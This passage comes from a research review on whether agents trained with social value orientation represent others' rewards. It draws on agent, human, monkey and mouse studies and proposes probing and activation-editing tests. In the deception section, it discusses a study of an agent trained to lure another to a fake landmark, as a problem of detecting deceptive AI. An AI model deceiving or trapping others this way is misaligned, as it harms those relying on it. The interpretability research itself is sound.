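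Zhang and colleagues then looked for activity that the two networks in a pair had in common. They searched for a weighted combination of units in one network that rises and falls together with a weighted combination in the other. To find these, they applied a standard matrix decomposition to the 256-by-256 matrix of covariances between the two sets of units, which yields pairs of combinations in order of covariance. They called a pair of combinations a shared dimension if its covariance and correlation were both higher than in 97.5 percent of comparisons with one network's activity shifted in time.

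The two networks are not connected, so any shared activity has to arise through the game. For example, if the explorer turns left and the chaser turns to follow it, activity related to the turn changes in both networks. Social pairs had significantly more shared dimensions than non-social pairs, and their top dimension was more strongly correlated.

A classifier could detect from the activity of social agents whether a collision was happening and whether the other agent was approaching or escaping. It could not identify the other agent's behaviour from the activity of non-social agents. This comparison provides little evidence about reward, because non-social agents had no input showing where the other agent was. Jiang and colleagues' agents, by contrast, received the same kinds of input in both phases.

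A further control addresses part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave non-social agents a view of their partner, either through the usual window or across the whole grid, and still found almost no shared dimensions. The control is convincing if the agents had this view throughout training, but if they received it only afterwards, their networks could not have learned to use it.

The chaser's network also represented the other agent's behaviour more strongly than the explorer's did. The difference remained when the researchers changed the size of the rewards, so they attribute it to the two roles. A chaser needs to locate the explorer, while an explorer can earn a lot by finding new squares. Among social chasers, those whose networks represented the explorer more strongly also collided with it more often. Role could similarly affect how strongly altruistic SVO agents represent each other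 when they split into cleaners and eaters.

### What happens without the shared dimensions

To test whether the shared activity affected behaviour, Zhang and colleagues removed the top ten shared dimensions from the chaser's activity just before the network used it to choose an action. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed farther away. As a control, the researchers removed 25 random dimensions that together accounted for about as much variance. This did not significantly reduce the chaser's social behaviour.

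UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* presents this as direct evidence that synchronised neural patterns cause social interaction, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The removed dimensions contained information about the explorer, and a chaser that cannot use this information will follow less well, whether or not its activity is synchronised with the explorer's. To show that synchrony itself matters, researchers would have to disrupt the match between the networks without removing either agent's information about the other.

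The removed dimensions may also have contained information about the chaser's own movements, since a chaser that follows an explorer moves along with it. The random control rules out that removing any activity of this size would have the same effect, but removing these particular dimensions could still have impaired the chaser's movement in general. Testing whether the chaser can still visit new squares as efficiently as before would help check this.

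Shared dimensions also appeared in three games with different incentives. In the first, a cooperative game, both agents earned a reward of 1 for interacting with each other, compared with 0.1 for exploring alone. The second was Coins, the mixed-motive game that McKee, Bai and Fiske used with SVO agents. The third was a competitive game from Melting Pot, in which gatherers earn reward by collecting apples and acorns, and capturers earn it by intercepting gatherers. The Melting Pot agents had trained with contrastive predictive coding, the same auxiliary loss as the SVO agents. Because shared dimensions appear in all three kinds of game, one cannot tell from their presence in a pair of agents whether either agent is prosocial.

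### Deception and cooperation can have the same effect

The deceptive agent's network reacted more to the red agent than the honest agent's did, but the response to a partner also grew when agents learned to cooperate. A strong response to others is therefore not necessarily a sign of bad intentions. The next table compares the agents with the weaker and stronger responses in each study, and shows how the success of the agents with the stronger response affected the other agent.

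| Study | Weaker response to the other agent | Stronger response to the other agent | Effect of success on the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carauleanu and colleagues | Honest agent, rewarded for reaching the goal | Deceptive agent, rewarded when the other nears the fake landmark | Gets trapped |
| Jiang and colleagues | Agents rewarded for poking independently | The same agents, rewarded for poking together | Earns almost the same reward |
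| Zhang and colleagues | Chasers rewarded only for visiting new squares | Chasers also rewarded for collisions | Earns less |

In all three studies, the agents that showed the stronger response were those whose reward depended on what the other agent did, whether they helped that agent or harmed it. The simplest explanation is that an agent's network tracks another agent when doing so helps it earn reward. A deceptive agent has to detect whether it has a follower, just as a cooperative agent has to detect whether its partner is ready.

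Jiang and colleagues provide the best support for this explanation, because they compared the same 20 agents with the same inputs under two reward rules. The other two comparisons are consistent with it but would be weak evidence on their own, since one apparently involves a single network of each kind and the other changed both the agents' rewards and what they could see. The studies found effects in the same direction, but the sizes of those effects cannot be compared because the measures differ. For example, doubling all of a network's activations would quadruple the squared difference in the deception experiment but would not change the share of variance that a partner's position explains.

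Carauleanu and colleagues did not train an altruistic blue agent, but the explanation also suggests what its network would look like. If the agent earned reward when the red agent reached the goal, it would benefit from noticing whether the red agent was following and waiting if the red agent fell behind. Its network should therefore react to the red agent's presence, so by the overlap measure it could look more like the deceptive agent than the honest one.

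### Dependence on others and concern for them

Comparing SVO agents would involve a different contrast, because even a selfish agent in Cleanup or Harvest loses reward if it ignores its co-players. Both 0° and 45° agents therefore have a reason to track them. The honest agent, the agents that poked independently and the non-social chasers could all ignore the other agent without losing reward.

These studies compare agents that depend on others with agents that do not, so they do not show that a 45° network would contain more information about co-players than a 0° network. The SVO question is whether concern for others adds anything to the network when both agents depend on others. If the argument from the training reward is right, it should add a response to co-players' rewards, at least in the critic.

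The studies also mostly measured something other than reward. Jiang and colleagues tested how well the partner's position explained a network's activity, and the overlap measure depends on whether the red agent is in range. A partner's position is related to its reward but does not determine it. In the nose-poke task, an agent next to its nose-poke square may be about to earn 4, or to poke alone and lose 0.5.

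Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring a co-player's outcome. They estimated how much of an agent's activity reflected its partner's behaviour, including the partner's arrival at a new square, which earns the explorer reward. But they combined these arrivals with other behaviour, such as escaping, so their estimate does not show whether the chaser's network represented the explorer's reward or only its movements. Even a clear signal of that reward would not indicate concern for the explorer, since the chaser's task was to get in its way.

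## How orientation shows in human and animal brains

None of the three network comparisons varied how much weight an agent gave to another's reward. Studies of people have come closer by comparing groups with different orientations. Researchers typically classify participants as prosocial or individualistic with a questionnaire such as the Slider Measure, then scan their brains while they judge divisions of money. The scans use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates neural activity from changes in blood oxygen. Because researchers don't assign the orientations, a difference between the groups can show that brain activity correlates with orientation, but not that orientation causes the difference.

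### Unequal offers and the amygdala

In an influential 2010 study, Masahiko Haruno and Christopher Frith asked participants to evaluate pairs of rewards, one for themselves and one for another person. They linked prosocial people's dislike of unfairness to activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion. This activity varied with the size of the gap between the two rewards. Haruno's group and others have since found the same response in prosocial people.

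The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Fairness Comes Down to Individual Differences in Gut Reactions* (2014), an interview with Frith, describes a follow-up study by Haruno, Minoru Kimura and Frith. Participants at a Japanese university played the ultimatum game, in which they saw a partner's proposal for splitting 500 yen. The proposals ranged from 250 yen each to 100 for one player and 400 for the other. If the participant refused, neither player got anything. While playing, participants also had to remember a five-digit number. In the easy condition it was always 12345, and in the hard condition it kept changing, which left them less capacity to think about the offer.

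Kuss, Falk and colleagues (2015), in *Neuronal correlates of social decision making are influenced by social value orientation*, considered whether prosocial people act intuitively while selfish people have to control egoistic impulses to be generous. The memory task bears on the same question. Frith had expected the harder task to make no difference, but it made prosocial participants more prosocial and individualists more individualistic. Activity in the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, followed the same pattern. Frontal regions also responded to unfair offers, but not in a way related to orientation. Frith said that the results needed replication with other ways of separating intuition from reflection.

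Inequality alone did not produce the response that prosocial people had shown in the ultimatum game. The response disappeared when different participants played a variant called the impunity game, in which a participant who refused an offer lost their own share but the partner kept theirs. Frith concluded that the activity encodes responses meant to change the situation, by restoring equality or punishing the partner. A researcher who recorded brain activity only during the impunity game might have concluded that prosocial people do not register unequal outcomes.

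The 2014 ultimatum game result concerns one part of being prosocial, the preference for equality, rather than the preference for a large total. Under the weighted-sum rule, no agent between 0° and 90° would refuse an offer, because accepting gives both players more than refusing does. Only an agent below −14.0° would refuse 100 yen when the partner gets 400, so an observer who fitted a weighted sum would classify someone who refused as competitive. Inequity aversion explains the refusal better. An agent that subtracts *a* times the amount by which it is behind from its own payoff should refuse this offer if *a* is above 1/3, and should refuse 150 yen when the partner gets 350 if *a* is above 0.75.

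Every offer in the game also divides the same 500 yen, so whenever the partner's share rises by 50 yen, the participant's falls by 50. Brain activity that increases with the partner's share could equally be a reaction to the participant getting less.

### A preferred angle for each person

A later experiment varied the two payoffs more freely. The researchers used two questionnaires to select 127 prosocial and individualistic men, and scanned them while they rated divisions on a scale from 1 to 4. Each division gave one amount to the participant and another to a partner, such as +4 and +3, or +3 and −4. The divisions lay on a circle of radius 5 centered on zero, excluding the quarter in which both people lose.

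The researchers fitted each man's ratings with a weighted sum of the two payoffs. The weights define a preferred angle φ, which has the same meaning as an orientation under the weighted-sum rule. They then calculated how far each division, at angle θ, was from the preferred one:

distance = 1 − cos(θ − φ)

The division that gives a man +3 and his partner −4 has a distance of 0.40 if his preferred angle is 0°, and 0.88 if it is 30°, because the partner's loss then counts too.

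Among men given a placebo, amygdala activity rose with this distance in the 30 prosocials but showed no such trend in the 30 individualists. The difference between the groups (p = 0.008) was about 0.7 standard deviations. If the responses are normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosocial man would have a stronger response than a randomly chosen individualist about 69 percent of the time. A region in the frontal cortex showed the opposite difference, but this result was not significant after correction for testing the whole brain.

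Because every division lies on the same circle, the distance is the weighted sum reversed and rescaled. The amygdala could therefore be tracking a single mixture of the two payoffs, like the output of a 45° critic, without a separate signal for the partner's payoff.

Using a different angle for each man could also make groups seem to differ when their brains respond identically. If a brain region responded to the partner's losses in the same way in everyone, and the divisions were spread evenly over this part of the circle, regressing its activity on the distance would give a slope of about 0.7 for a man at 45° and −0.3 for a man at 0°, only because the same activity was compared with different formulas. However, individual angles explained amygdala activity better than reference points that ignored personal preferences, which counts against this explanation. Estimating separate responses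 to the two payoffs would test it more directly.

People with different orientations may also differ in other ways. For example, the amygdala's response to inequality predicts depression scores, particularly in prosocial people. The experiment partly addressed this problem by giving about half the men a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin instead of the placebo. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew who had received which. Oxytocin moved the individualists' preferred angle in a prosocial direction (p = 0.031), and their amygdala activity now rose with the distance. A second experiment, in which 80 men took both sprays on different occasions, reproduced the change in preference but did not include brain scans.

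In prosocial men, by contrast, the amygdala's response to distance disappeared under oxytocin, but their preferred angle did not change significantly and remained more prosocial than the individualists'. A prosocial preference can therefore persist without a detectable amygdala response to distance. The researchers suggest that social pressure may have kept these men from acting more selfishly, but another part of the brain may also have supported the preference.

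### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Studies of kidney donors select people by a sacrifice they made instead of by a questionnaire. In *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (2018), Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues compared 25 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 27 matched controls. They measured brain activity when participants felt or waited for pain, and when a stranger did. Activity in the anterior insula, a region involved in pain and fear, overlapped more between the two situations in donors than in controls.

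Kidney donation seems to be related to how people value others' outcomes, though it is not a measure of SVO. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, studied six groups that had taken large risks or made large sacrifices for others, including kidney donors. Valuing other people's outcomes unusually highly was among the features that best distinguished these groups from controls.

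A person's own pain and the pain they observe in others could activate the same brain region in different patterns. To check for this, O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress in costly altruism*, reanalysed the donor data with a classifier, which works like a probe. They trained it to distinguish painful from painless trials using a participant's own experience, then tested it on the activity recorded while that person watched the stranger. They also did the reverse. If the classifier works in both directions, own and observed pain share a pattern. The overlap measure for the honest and deceptive agents did not include this kind of test.

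The classifier transferred better in donors than in controls, both for pain and for the fearful wait before it. The two groups rated the stranger's pain similarly, averaging 4.1 among donors and 3.9 among controls, so the controls evidently knew about as much as the donors about how the stranger was doing. But the donors' brain responses to the stranger's pain were more like their responses to their own. Comparing networks could similarly show that prosocial and selfish agents hold the same information about a co-player's reward, but that only the prosocial ones encode it the way they encode their own.

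The difference also depended on what participants were trying to do. In a run where the experimenters asked everyone to imagine the stranger's thoughts and feelings, the groups' results for pain no longer differed significantly, although their results for fear still differed in another region. O'Connell and colleagues conclude that donors are more inclined to empathise with pain spontaneously, but controls can do it about as well when asked.

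The two papers analyse the same scanning data, so the second is not an independent replication. The insula responds to many kinds of important event, so a classifier that works on both own and observed pain might be detecting general alarm rather than pain. Donors needed much stronger pressure than controls to report the same pain (40 versus 26 pounds per square inch), though the group differences remained when O'Connell and colleagues controlled for this. The psychology writer Christian Jarrett reports that the 2018 team acknowledged its findings may not apply to less exceptional altruists.

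### Whether own and others' rewards share a system

Meta-analyses, which pool results from many scanning studies, differ on how far own and others' rewards share brain regions. One found that receiving a reward and seeing someone else receive one both activate the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing things. The nucleus accumbens responded more to one's own reward, while regions involved in thinking about other minds responded more to the other person's. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2019) compared prosocial behaviour with reward in *Separate Neural Systems Value Prosocial Behaviors and Reward* and argued that the two involve separate systems. Both results can be right, because acting generously is different from watching someone receive a reward. Neither analysis compared people with different orientations.

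Even when two events activate the same brain region, different neurons may respond to each. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* (Zoh, Chang and Crockett, 2021) notes that fMRI is too coarse to establish whether the same neurons compute value in social and non-social decisions. Electrode recordings of single neurons are the closest biological comparison to studies of artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit.

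### Neurons for one's own reward and another's

*Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions* (Chang, 2013) describes recordings that Chang made with Jean-François Gariépy and Michael Platt in three frontal areas of monkeys' brains. A monkey made decisions that delivered juice to itself, to another monkey or to neither (*An Emerging Field of Primate Social Neurophysiology*). The table shows four types of neuron the researchers found and the outcomes each type signalled.

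| Where the neurons were common | Juice to self | Juice to the other | Juice to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | yes | no | no |
| Anterior cingulate sulcus | no | yes | yes |
| Anterior cingulate gyrus, one group | no | yes | no |
| Anterior cingulate gyrus, another group | yes | yes | no |

The neurons in the sulcus signal that the monkey itself has missed out. Without the trials in which nobody got juice, they would look like the neurons that signal the other monkey's reward. Without the trials in which the monkey itself got juice, the two groups in the gyrus would look the same, and without those in which the other monkey got it, the second group would look like the orbitofrontal neurons. The same problem would arise in an experiment on networks if a co-player ate an apple only when the agent lost one.

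Neurons in the macaque dorsomedial prefrontal cortex also represent reward prediction errors, the differences between received and expected reward, separately for the monkey itself and its partner. In *The macaque medial prefrontal cortex simultaneously represents self and others' reward prediction error*, Noritake and Isoda showed two monkeys the same images, which predicted different rewards. The neurons' signals differed according to which monkey the error concerned and whether the reward was better or worse than expected. An agent trained on a weighted sum of its own and others' rewards can learn without this separation, because its training corrects only errors in predicting the sum.

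*Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* reports that neurons in the monkey amygdala encoded the amount of juice in these social decisions but not which monkey received it. This does not contradict the human amygdala findings, which came from measuring reactions to inequality. But a region whose activity differs between prosocial and selfish people may not be where the brain tracks who gets what.

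Basile, Schafroth and colleagues (2020) studied monkeys before and after damage to the anterior cingulate cortex and found that the damage disrupted their prosocial tendencies (*The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences from vicarious reinforcement in monkeys*). *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* notes that the monkeys may no longer have found it rewarding to give juice to others, or may have had trouble linking the images on the screen to the outcomes. Ablating units in an agent's network could produce the same ambiguity, since the agent may stop helping because it has lost a preference or because it no longer recognises when it can help.

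Neurons that signal another monkey's reward don't show that a monkey would give up its own reward to provide it. *Impact of internal and external factors on prosocial choices in rhesus macaques* (Sallet, Emberton and colleagues, 2021) gave 12 monkeys choices about who would get a reward. Dominant monkeys were more likely than subordinate ones to choose a reward for both over a reward for themselves alone. The monkeys did not make prosocial choices when they had to give up their own reward. If the rewards are equal, choosing a reward for both requires a weighted-sum orientation only slightly above 0°, while giving up one's own reward for the other monkey requires one above 45°. These were different monkeys from those in the recordings, and neither study compared neurons between monkeys with different orientations.

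### Mice that watch their partners

In the mouse half of their study, Jiang and colleagues recorded 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of 17 pairs of mice. The mice in each pair were separated by a transparent divider and had to poke their noses into ports within 0.75 seconds of each other for both to get water. The neurons strongly represented the partner's location, especially when a mouse had to decide whether to coordinate, and mice with stronger representations of their partners cooperated better. Silencing the region reduced the mice's success. Both partners earned their reward together, as the artificial agents did, so we cannot tell from the recordings whether neurons were responding to the partner's reward or the mouse's own.

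In a control condition, one mouse could get water by poking alone, while its partner still got water only when both poked at the same time. Coordination fell to chance level. Mice that track their partners only to get water for themselves would behave this way, although the first mouse may not have known that its partner still needed its help.

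## What a direct test would have to show

Researchers can set an agent's orientation, unlike a person's or a monkey's, and then read every unit in its network. A search of published papers and preprints up to December 2026 found no study that trained agents with assigned SVO angles and then probed or altered their activations. McKee and colleagues analysed only their agents' behaviour, as did Madhushani and colleagues.

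### The nearest studies use language models

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the SVO profiles of human participants and had the models play the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or pass. The player who stops takes 75 percent of a shared pot, and passing lets the pot grow. At nearly every step, models with a more prosocial profile were less likely to stop. The profiles also brought the models' choices closer to those of people, cutting the average error by 25 percent in one version of the game and 36 percent in another. Without a profile, the models' scores on the Slider Measure changed with the wording of the prompt. Saponara and colleagues used the probabilities of the models' answers and did not examine the models' internal activity.

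*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) looks inside a model playing the Dictator Game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum with another. Changing one word in the prompt's description of the model's persona switches the split between generous and selfish. The researchers compared the model's internal features under the two prompts, then altered the features that differed to see whether giving changed. They repeated this with other decisions and used reasoning puzzles as a placebo test. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) reports features that push a language-model agent between defecting and cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

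These studies set the orientation with a prompt, so they cannot show how learning from a prosocial reward changes a network. A feature that increases giving may also represent something like "I am a generous character" rather than how much the other player gets. A test on SVO agents has to look for information about the other player's payoff inside the network.

### Separating a co-player's reward from its movements

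The weighted-sum rule suits such a test better than the target-angle rule because it makes a 0° agent's reward independent of its co-players' rewards. The angles should include −45°, where a critic depends on those rewards as strongly as it does at 45°. Madhushani and colleagues' lowest angle, −15°, gives co-players' rewards only about a third as much weight (0.26 against 0.71).

The game would also have to change, because in Cleanup and Harvest a probe could succeed on a network that only tracks movement. Suppose each co-player wears a badge that shows whether apples are worth 0 or 2 to it. The co-players are networks that were trained in the ordinary game and no longer learn, so they chase apples the same way whichever badge they wear, and the badge affects only their reward. Reading the badge then benefits 45° and −45° agents but not a 0° agent.

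The number of networks matters more than the number of recorded episodes. Madhushani and colleagues used three random seeds, and McKee and colleagues trained four uniform populations per angle. Researchers would need about 17 independently trained networks at each angle to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two angles at the 5 percent significance level, and about 33 to detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. Agents that learn together influence one another, so each population counts as one observation, but an agent that learns among fixed co-players counts as a separate observation.

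Madhushani and colleagues trained each agent on a billion frames, and repeating that for dozens of seeds would take a lot of compute. A smaller game would reduce the amount needed. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) needed 15 million steps on a single graphics processor to train an agent that works with many different partners.

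### Showing every network the same episodes

After training, each network should receive the same stored episodes. Otherwise, a cleaner's activity would mostly reflect the river, and an eater's would mostly reflect the orchard. Because the networks are recurrent, they should receive each episode one observation at a time, starting from the first step. Garcin and colleagues dealt with unequal data by dividing the information in a representation by the information available in the observations. With identical episodes, the information available in the observations is the same for every network.

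The stored episodes should come in equal numbers from cleaners and eaters at every angle. Every network will be tested on some scenes unlike those in its training, and a balanced set at least spreads this problem evenly.

A critic predicts what will happen if its own policy chooses the actions, but the recording continues with another agent's actions. Researchers can limit this mismatch by using moments when the recorded agent is too far away to affect what the co-player gets over roughly the next ten steps.

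### Decoding the co-player's coming reward

Mon-Williams and colleagues showed that a probe can decode a partner's hidden traits from an ordinary recurrent agent. Their agents played Overcooked, a game where two cooks share the reward for each soup they deliver. Partners differed in their speed at preparing ingredients and at serving. The agent had 128 recurrent units, no auxiliary loss and no built-in model of its partner, but it could tell the partner which job to do.

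The researchers recorded the agent's activity with 46 partners in five kitchens and trained linear probes to recover each partner's speeds. At the first step, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent watched its partner work. They worked best on agents that had trained with many partners and could assign the jobs, and much worse on agents that had trained with as many partners but could not do so. When a new partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through an episode, the agent's activity moved towards the pattern typical of such partners, and the agent changed its instructions.

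The comparison between agents with and without control over the jobs supports the idea that a network tracks what is useful to it. A test of SVO would need a stronger baseline than the study's random numbers, because even an untrained recurrent network passes on some of its input, including how often a partner moves. It would also need to compare networks on the same episodes. In this study, each network's recordings appear to come from its own episodes, so part of the difference could reflect what the partners were doing.

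For SVO agents, the probe's target is the co-player's reward over the next few steps. The measure of interest is how much the activations add to a prediction that already uses the agent's own coming reward and everyone's position:

gain = R²(own reward, positions, activations) − R²(own reward, positions)

R² is the share of the variation in the co-player's reward that a model predicts in episodes it was not fitted to. Suppose the agent's own reward and positions explain 60 percent, and adding a trained network's activations raises this to 72 percent. If an untrained network with the same architecture raises it to 67 percent, training accounts for 5 of the 12 percentage points.

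The test should also include a baseline that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a probe given only the raw observation. If it does as well as a probe given the network's activations, the activation probe may be computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. They also avoided plain accuracy, because most of the events they wanted to predict never happened. Accuracy would be misleading for apples too. If a co-player eats one at 5 percent of steps, a probe that always predicts "no apple" is right 95 percent of the time.

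A 45° network could still pass this test without a separate estimate of its co-player's reward. Its value estimate combines the two rewards, so a probe with access to the agent's own reward can subtract it to get the co-player's. To check for this, researchers could remove from the activations everything that linearly predicts the critic's output and run the probe again. The probe can then recover the co-player's reward only if the network estimates the two rewards separately, in which case the activations still carry the difference between them.

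In Madhushani and colleagues' architecture, the policy and the critic each have their own layer after the shared recurrent one, so researchers can examine them separately. Information that appears in the shared layer and the critic's layer but not in the policy's layer is probably not guiding the agent's actions.

### The sign of the critic's response

The second prediction is about how the critic uses the information. Researchers would run the network twice on the moment just before a co-player eats an apple that the agent could not have reached, changing only the badge, from 0 to 2. With two players, an accurate critic's output should change by 2 sin θ, which is −1.41 at −45°, 0 at 0° and +1.41 at 45°.

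Dividing this change by 2 gives the critic's response to one extra unit of reward for the co-player. Its response to one extra unit for the agent itself should be cos θ, so the first response divided by the second should be tan θ. The arctangent of the measured ratio is the orientation implied by the critic. If the critic's output rises by 0.3 for the co-player's unit and 0.9 for the agent's own, the implied orientation is 18.4°. An implied angle well below the assigned one would mean the critic had not fully learned its training reward. Madhushani and colleagues' training method rescales rewards, which could change the size of both responses but not their ratio.

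### Altering the policy's estimate

A critic could have exactly the right response while the policy ignores the co-player's reward. To test the policy, researchers need scenes in which the badge should change the best action. Two would be enough:

- In the yielding scene, the agent can take an apple worth 1 to it or leave it for the co-player.
- In the blocking scene, the agent can eat an apple worth 1 elsewhere or give it up to stand between the co-player and the co-player's apple.

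The table shows the best action under the weighted-sum rule with two players, first when apples are worth 0 to the co-player and then when they are worth 2.

| Scene | −45° | 0° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | take, take | take, take | take, leave |
| Blocking | eat, block | eat, eat | eat, eat |

Without the blocking scene, the competitive agent would look just like the selfish one, because both always take the apple in the yielding scene.

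Changing the badge shows whether the policy uses it at all. The next step is to leave the badge at 0 and edit the activations so that the probe reads 2. If the 45° agent then leaves the apple, the policy acts on the information the probe found. The edit should go into the policy's own layer or the shared layer. The same edit in the critic's layer is a control, because that layer cannot affect the action.

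Bush and colleagues carried out this kind of edit on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Their probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. To change the agent's plan, they edited a square's activations by adding the probe's vector for a different prediction. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They succeeded in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 percent with random vectors of similar size. Getting the agent to push a box along a longer route was harder. The probe vectors succeeded in 56 to 81 percent of attempts, and random vectors in 4 to 32 percent.

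Those levels were simple, and the size of the edit can matter. A revised version of *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that adding a fixed vector was not precise enough on standard difficult levels. The edits changed the agent's behaviour only when the method also set the probe's scores for the competing answers to zero. If an edit does not change an SVO agent's helping behaviour, researchers should try a more precise edit before concluding that the policy ignores its co-player's reward.

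This test also needs two controls, random vectors of the same size and a task in which the agent gathers apples alone. If an edit stops the agent from taking any apples, it has damaged the agent's ability to forage, and the apples left behind are not evidence of concern for others.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) intervenes on agents in multi-agent games from Melting Pot, including one with mixed incentives. The agents are trained with an extra loss that makes the policy pass through concepts chosen by the researchers. Altering a concept and measuring how much performance drops can then distinguish agents that coordinate from those that act independently, and may expose lazy agents. This design would not suit the SVO question, because the extra loss would put co-player outcomes into every network, whatever the agent's orientation. The same measurement could be applied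 to agents trained without the extra loss, using a probe in place of the built-in concepts.

### Using roles to separate preference from behaviour

Agents with the same assigned orientation can become cleaners or eaters, which complicates comparisons between whole populations but lets researchers separate the effects of orientation and role. In the two-player version of Cleanup described earlier, selfish (0°) pairs and pairs that shared their reward equally (45°) all split into one cleaner and one free-riding eater. This gives four groups: 0° cleaners, 0° eaters, 45° cleaners and 45° eaters. Comparing 0° with 45° agents in the same role shows the effect of orientation while behaviour stays roughly the same, and comparing cleaners with eaters at the same angle shows the effect of role.

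Ignoring roles could produce a false result. Suppose the probe's gain is 12 points in eaters and 4 points in cleaners, regardless of orientation. A group of selfish agents that all eat would average 12 points, while a group of altruists in which seven out of ten clean would average 6.4. The researchers might conclude that altruism had weakened the network's representation of others.

A study of mice suggests that roles can have such effects. *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior* reports that, in pairs that cooperated, the medial prefrontal cortex represented the partner's position differently in leaders and followers. Disrupting the region impaired cooperation, particularly when it was disrupted in followers.

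Agents that settle into a role on their own may also differ in other ways, such as how well they learned to forage. Researchers could instead influence the role by randomly assigning each learning agent a fixed partner that only cleans or only eats. In a small game, even a selfish agent should learn to clean if its partner never does.

### What each pattern of results would mean

The three measurements could give several combinations of results. In the table, "expected signs" means that when the co-player's apple becomes more valuable, the critic's output falls at −45°, does not change at 0° and rises at 45°.

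| Conclusion | Decoding the co-player's reward | Critic's response | Raising the policy's estimate of that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial agents represent others more | Better at 45° than at 0° and −45° | Expected signs | More yielding at 45° |
| Agents with any stake in others' rewards represent them more | Better at 45° and −45° than at 0° | Expected signs | More yielding at 45°, more blocking at −45° |
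| Same representation, different use | Equal at all three angles | Expected signs | More yielding at 45°, more blocking at −45° |
| No difference | Equal at all three angles | The same at all angles | The same effect at all angles, or none |

The argument from the training reward predicts the second row, at least for the critic. Researchers could not tell the second row apart from the first without the −45° agents. The third row would resemble the result of Yoshida and Man, whose agent could see its partner's energy but rarely shared food unless its own reward also depended on that energy.

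The last row is nearly impossible for the critic under the weighted-sum rule, because a critic that responds the same way at every angle must predict its training reward badly at some of them. Researchers who saw this result would first check the critic's accuracy. The policy, however, could realistically produce the last row. A 45° agent might learn to clean whenever the river is dirty and never use the badge. Its critic would then show the expected signs, but its policy would not differ from a selfish cleaner's. Researchers should report the two results as separate findings.

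The third and fourth rows both require evidence that decoding is equal, which a non-significant difference does not provide. Researchers could decide in advance that a gap of less than, say, 2 points of explained variation is too small to matter, and claim equality only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. They also need to check that the probe can find a co-player's outcome when the network encodes it. One control group in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* offers a suitable check, because its policies received a direct measure of how far ahead or behind each agent was. A probe that cannot find this measure in those networks is too weak to show that selfish and prosocial agents are alike.
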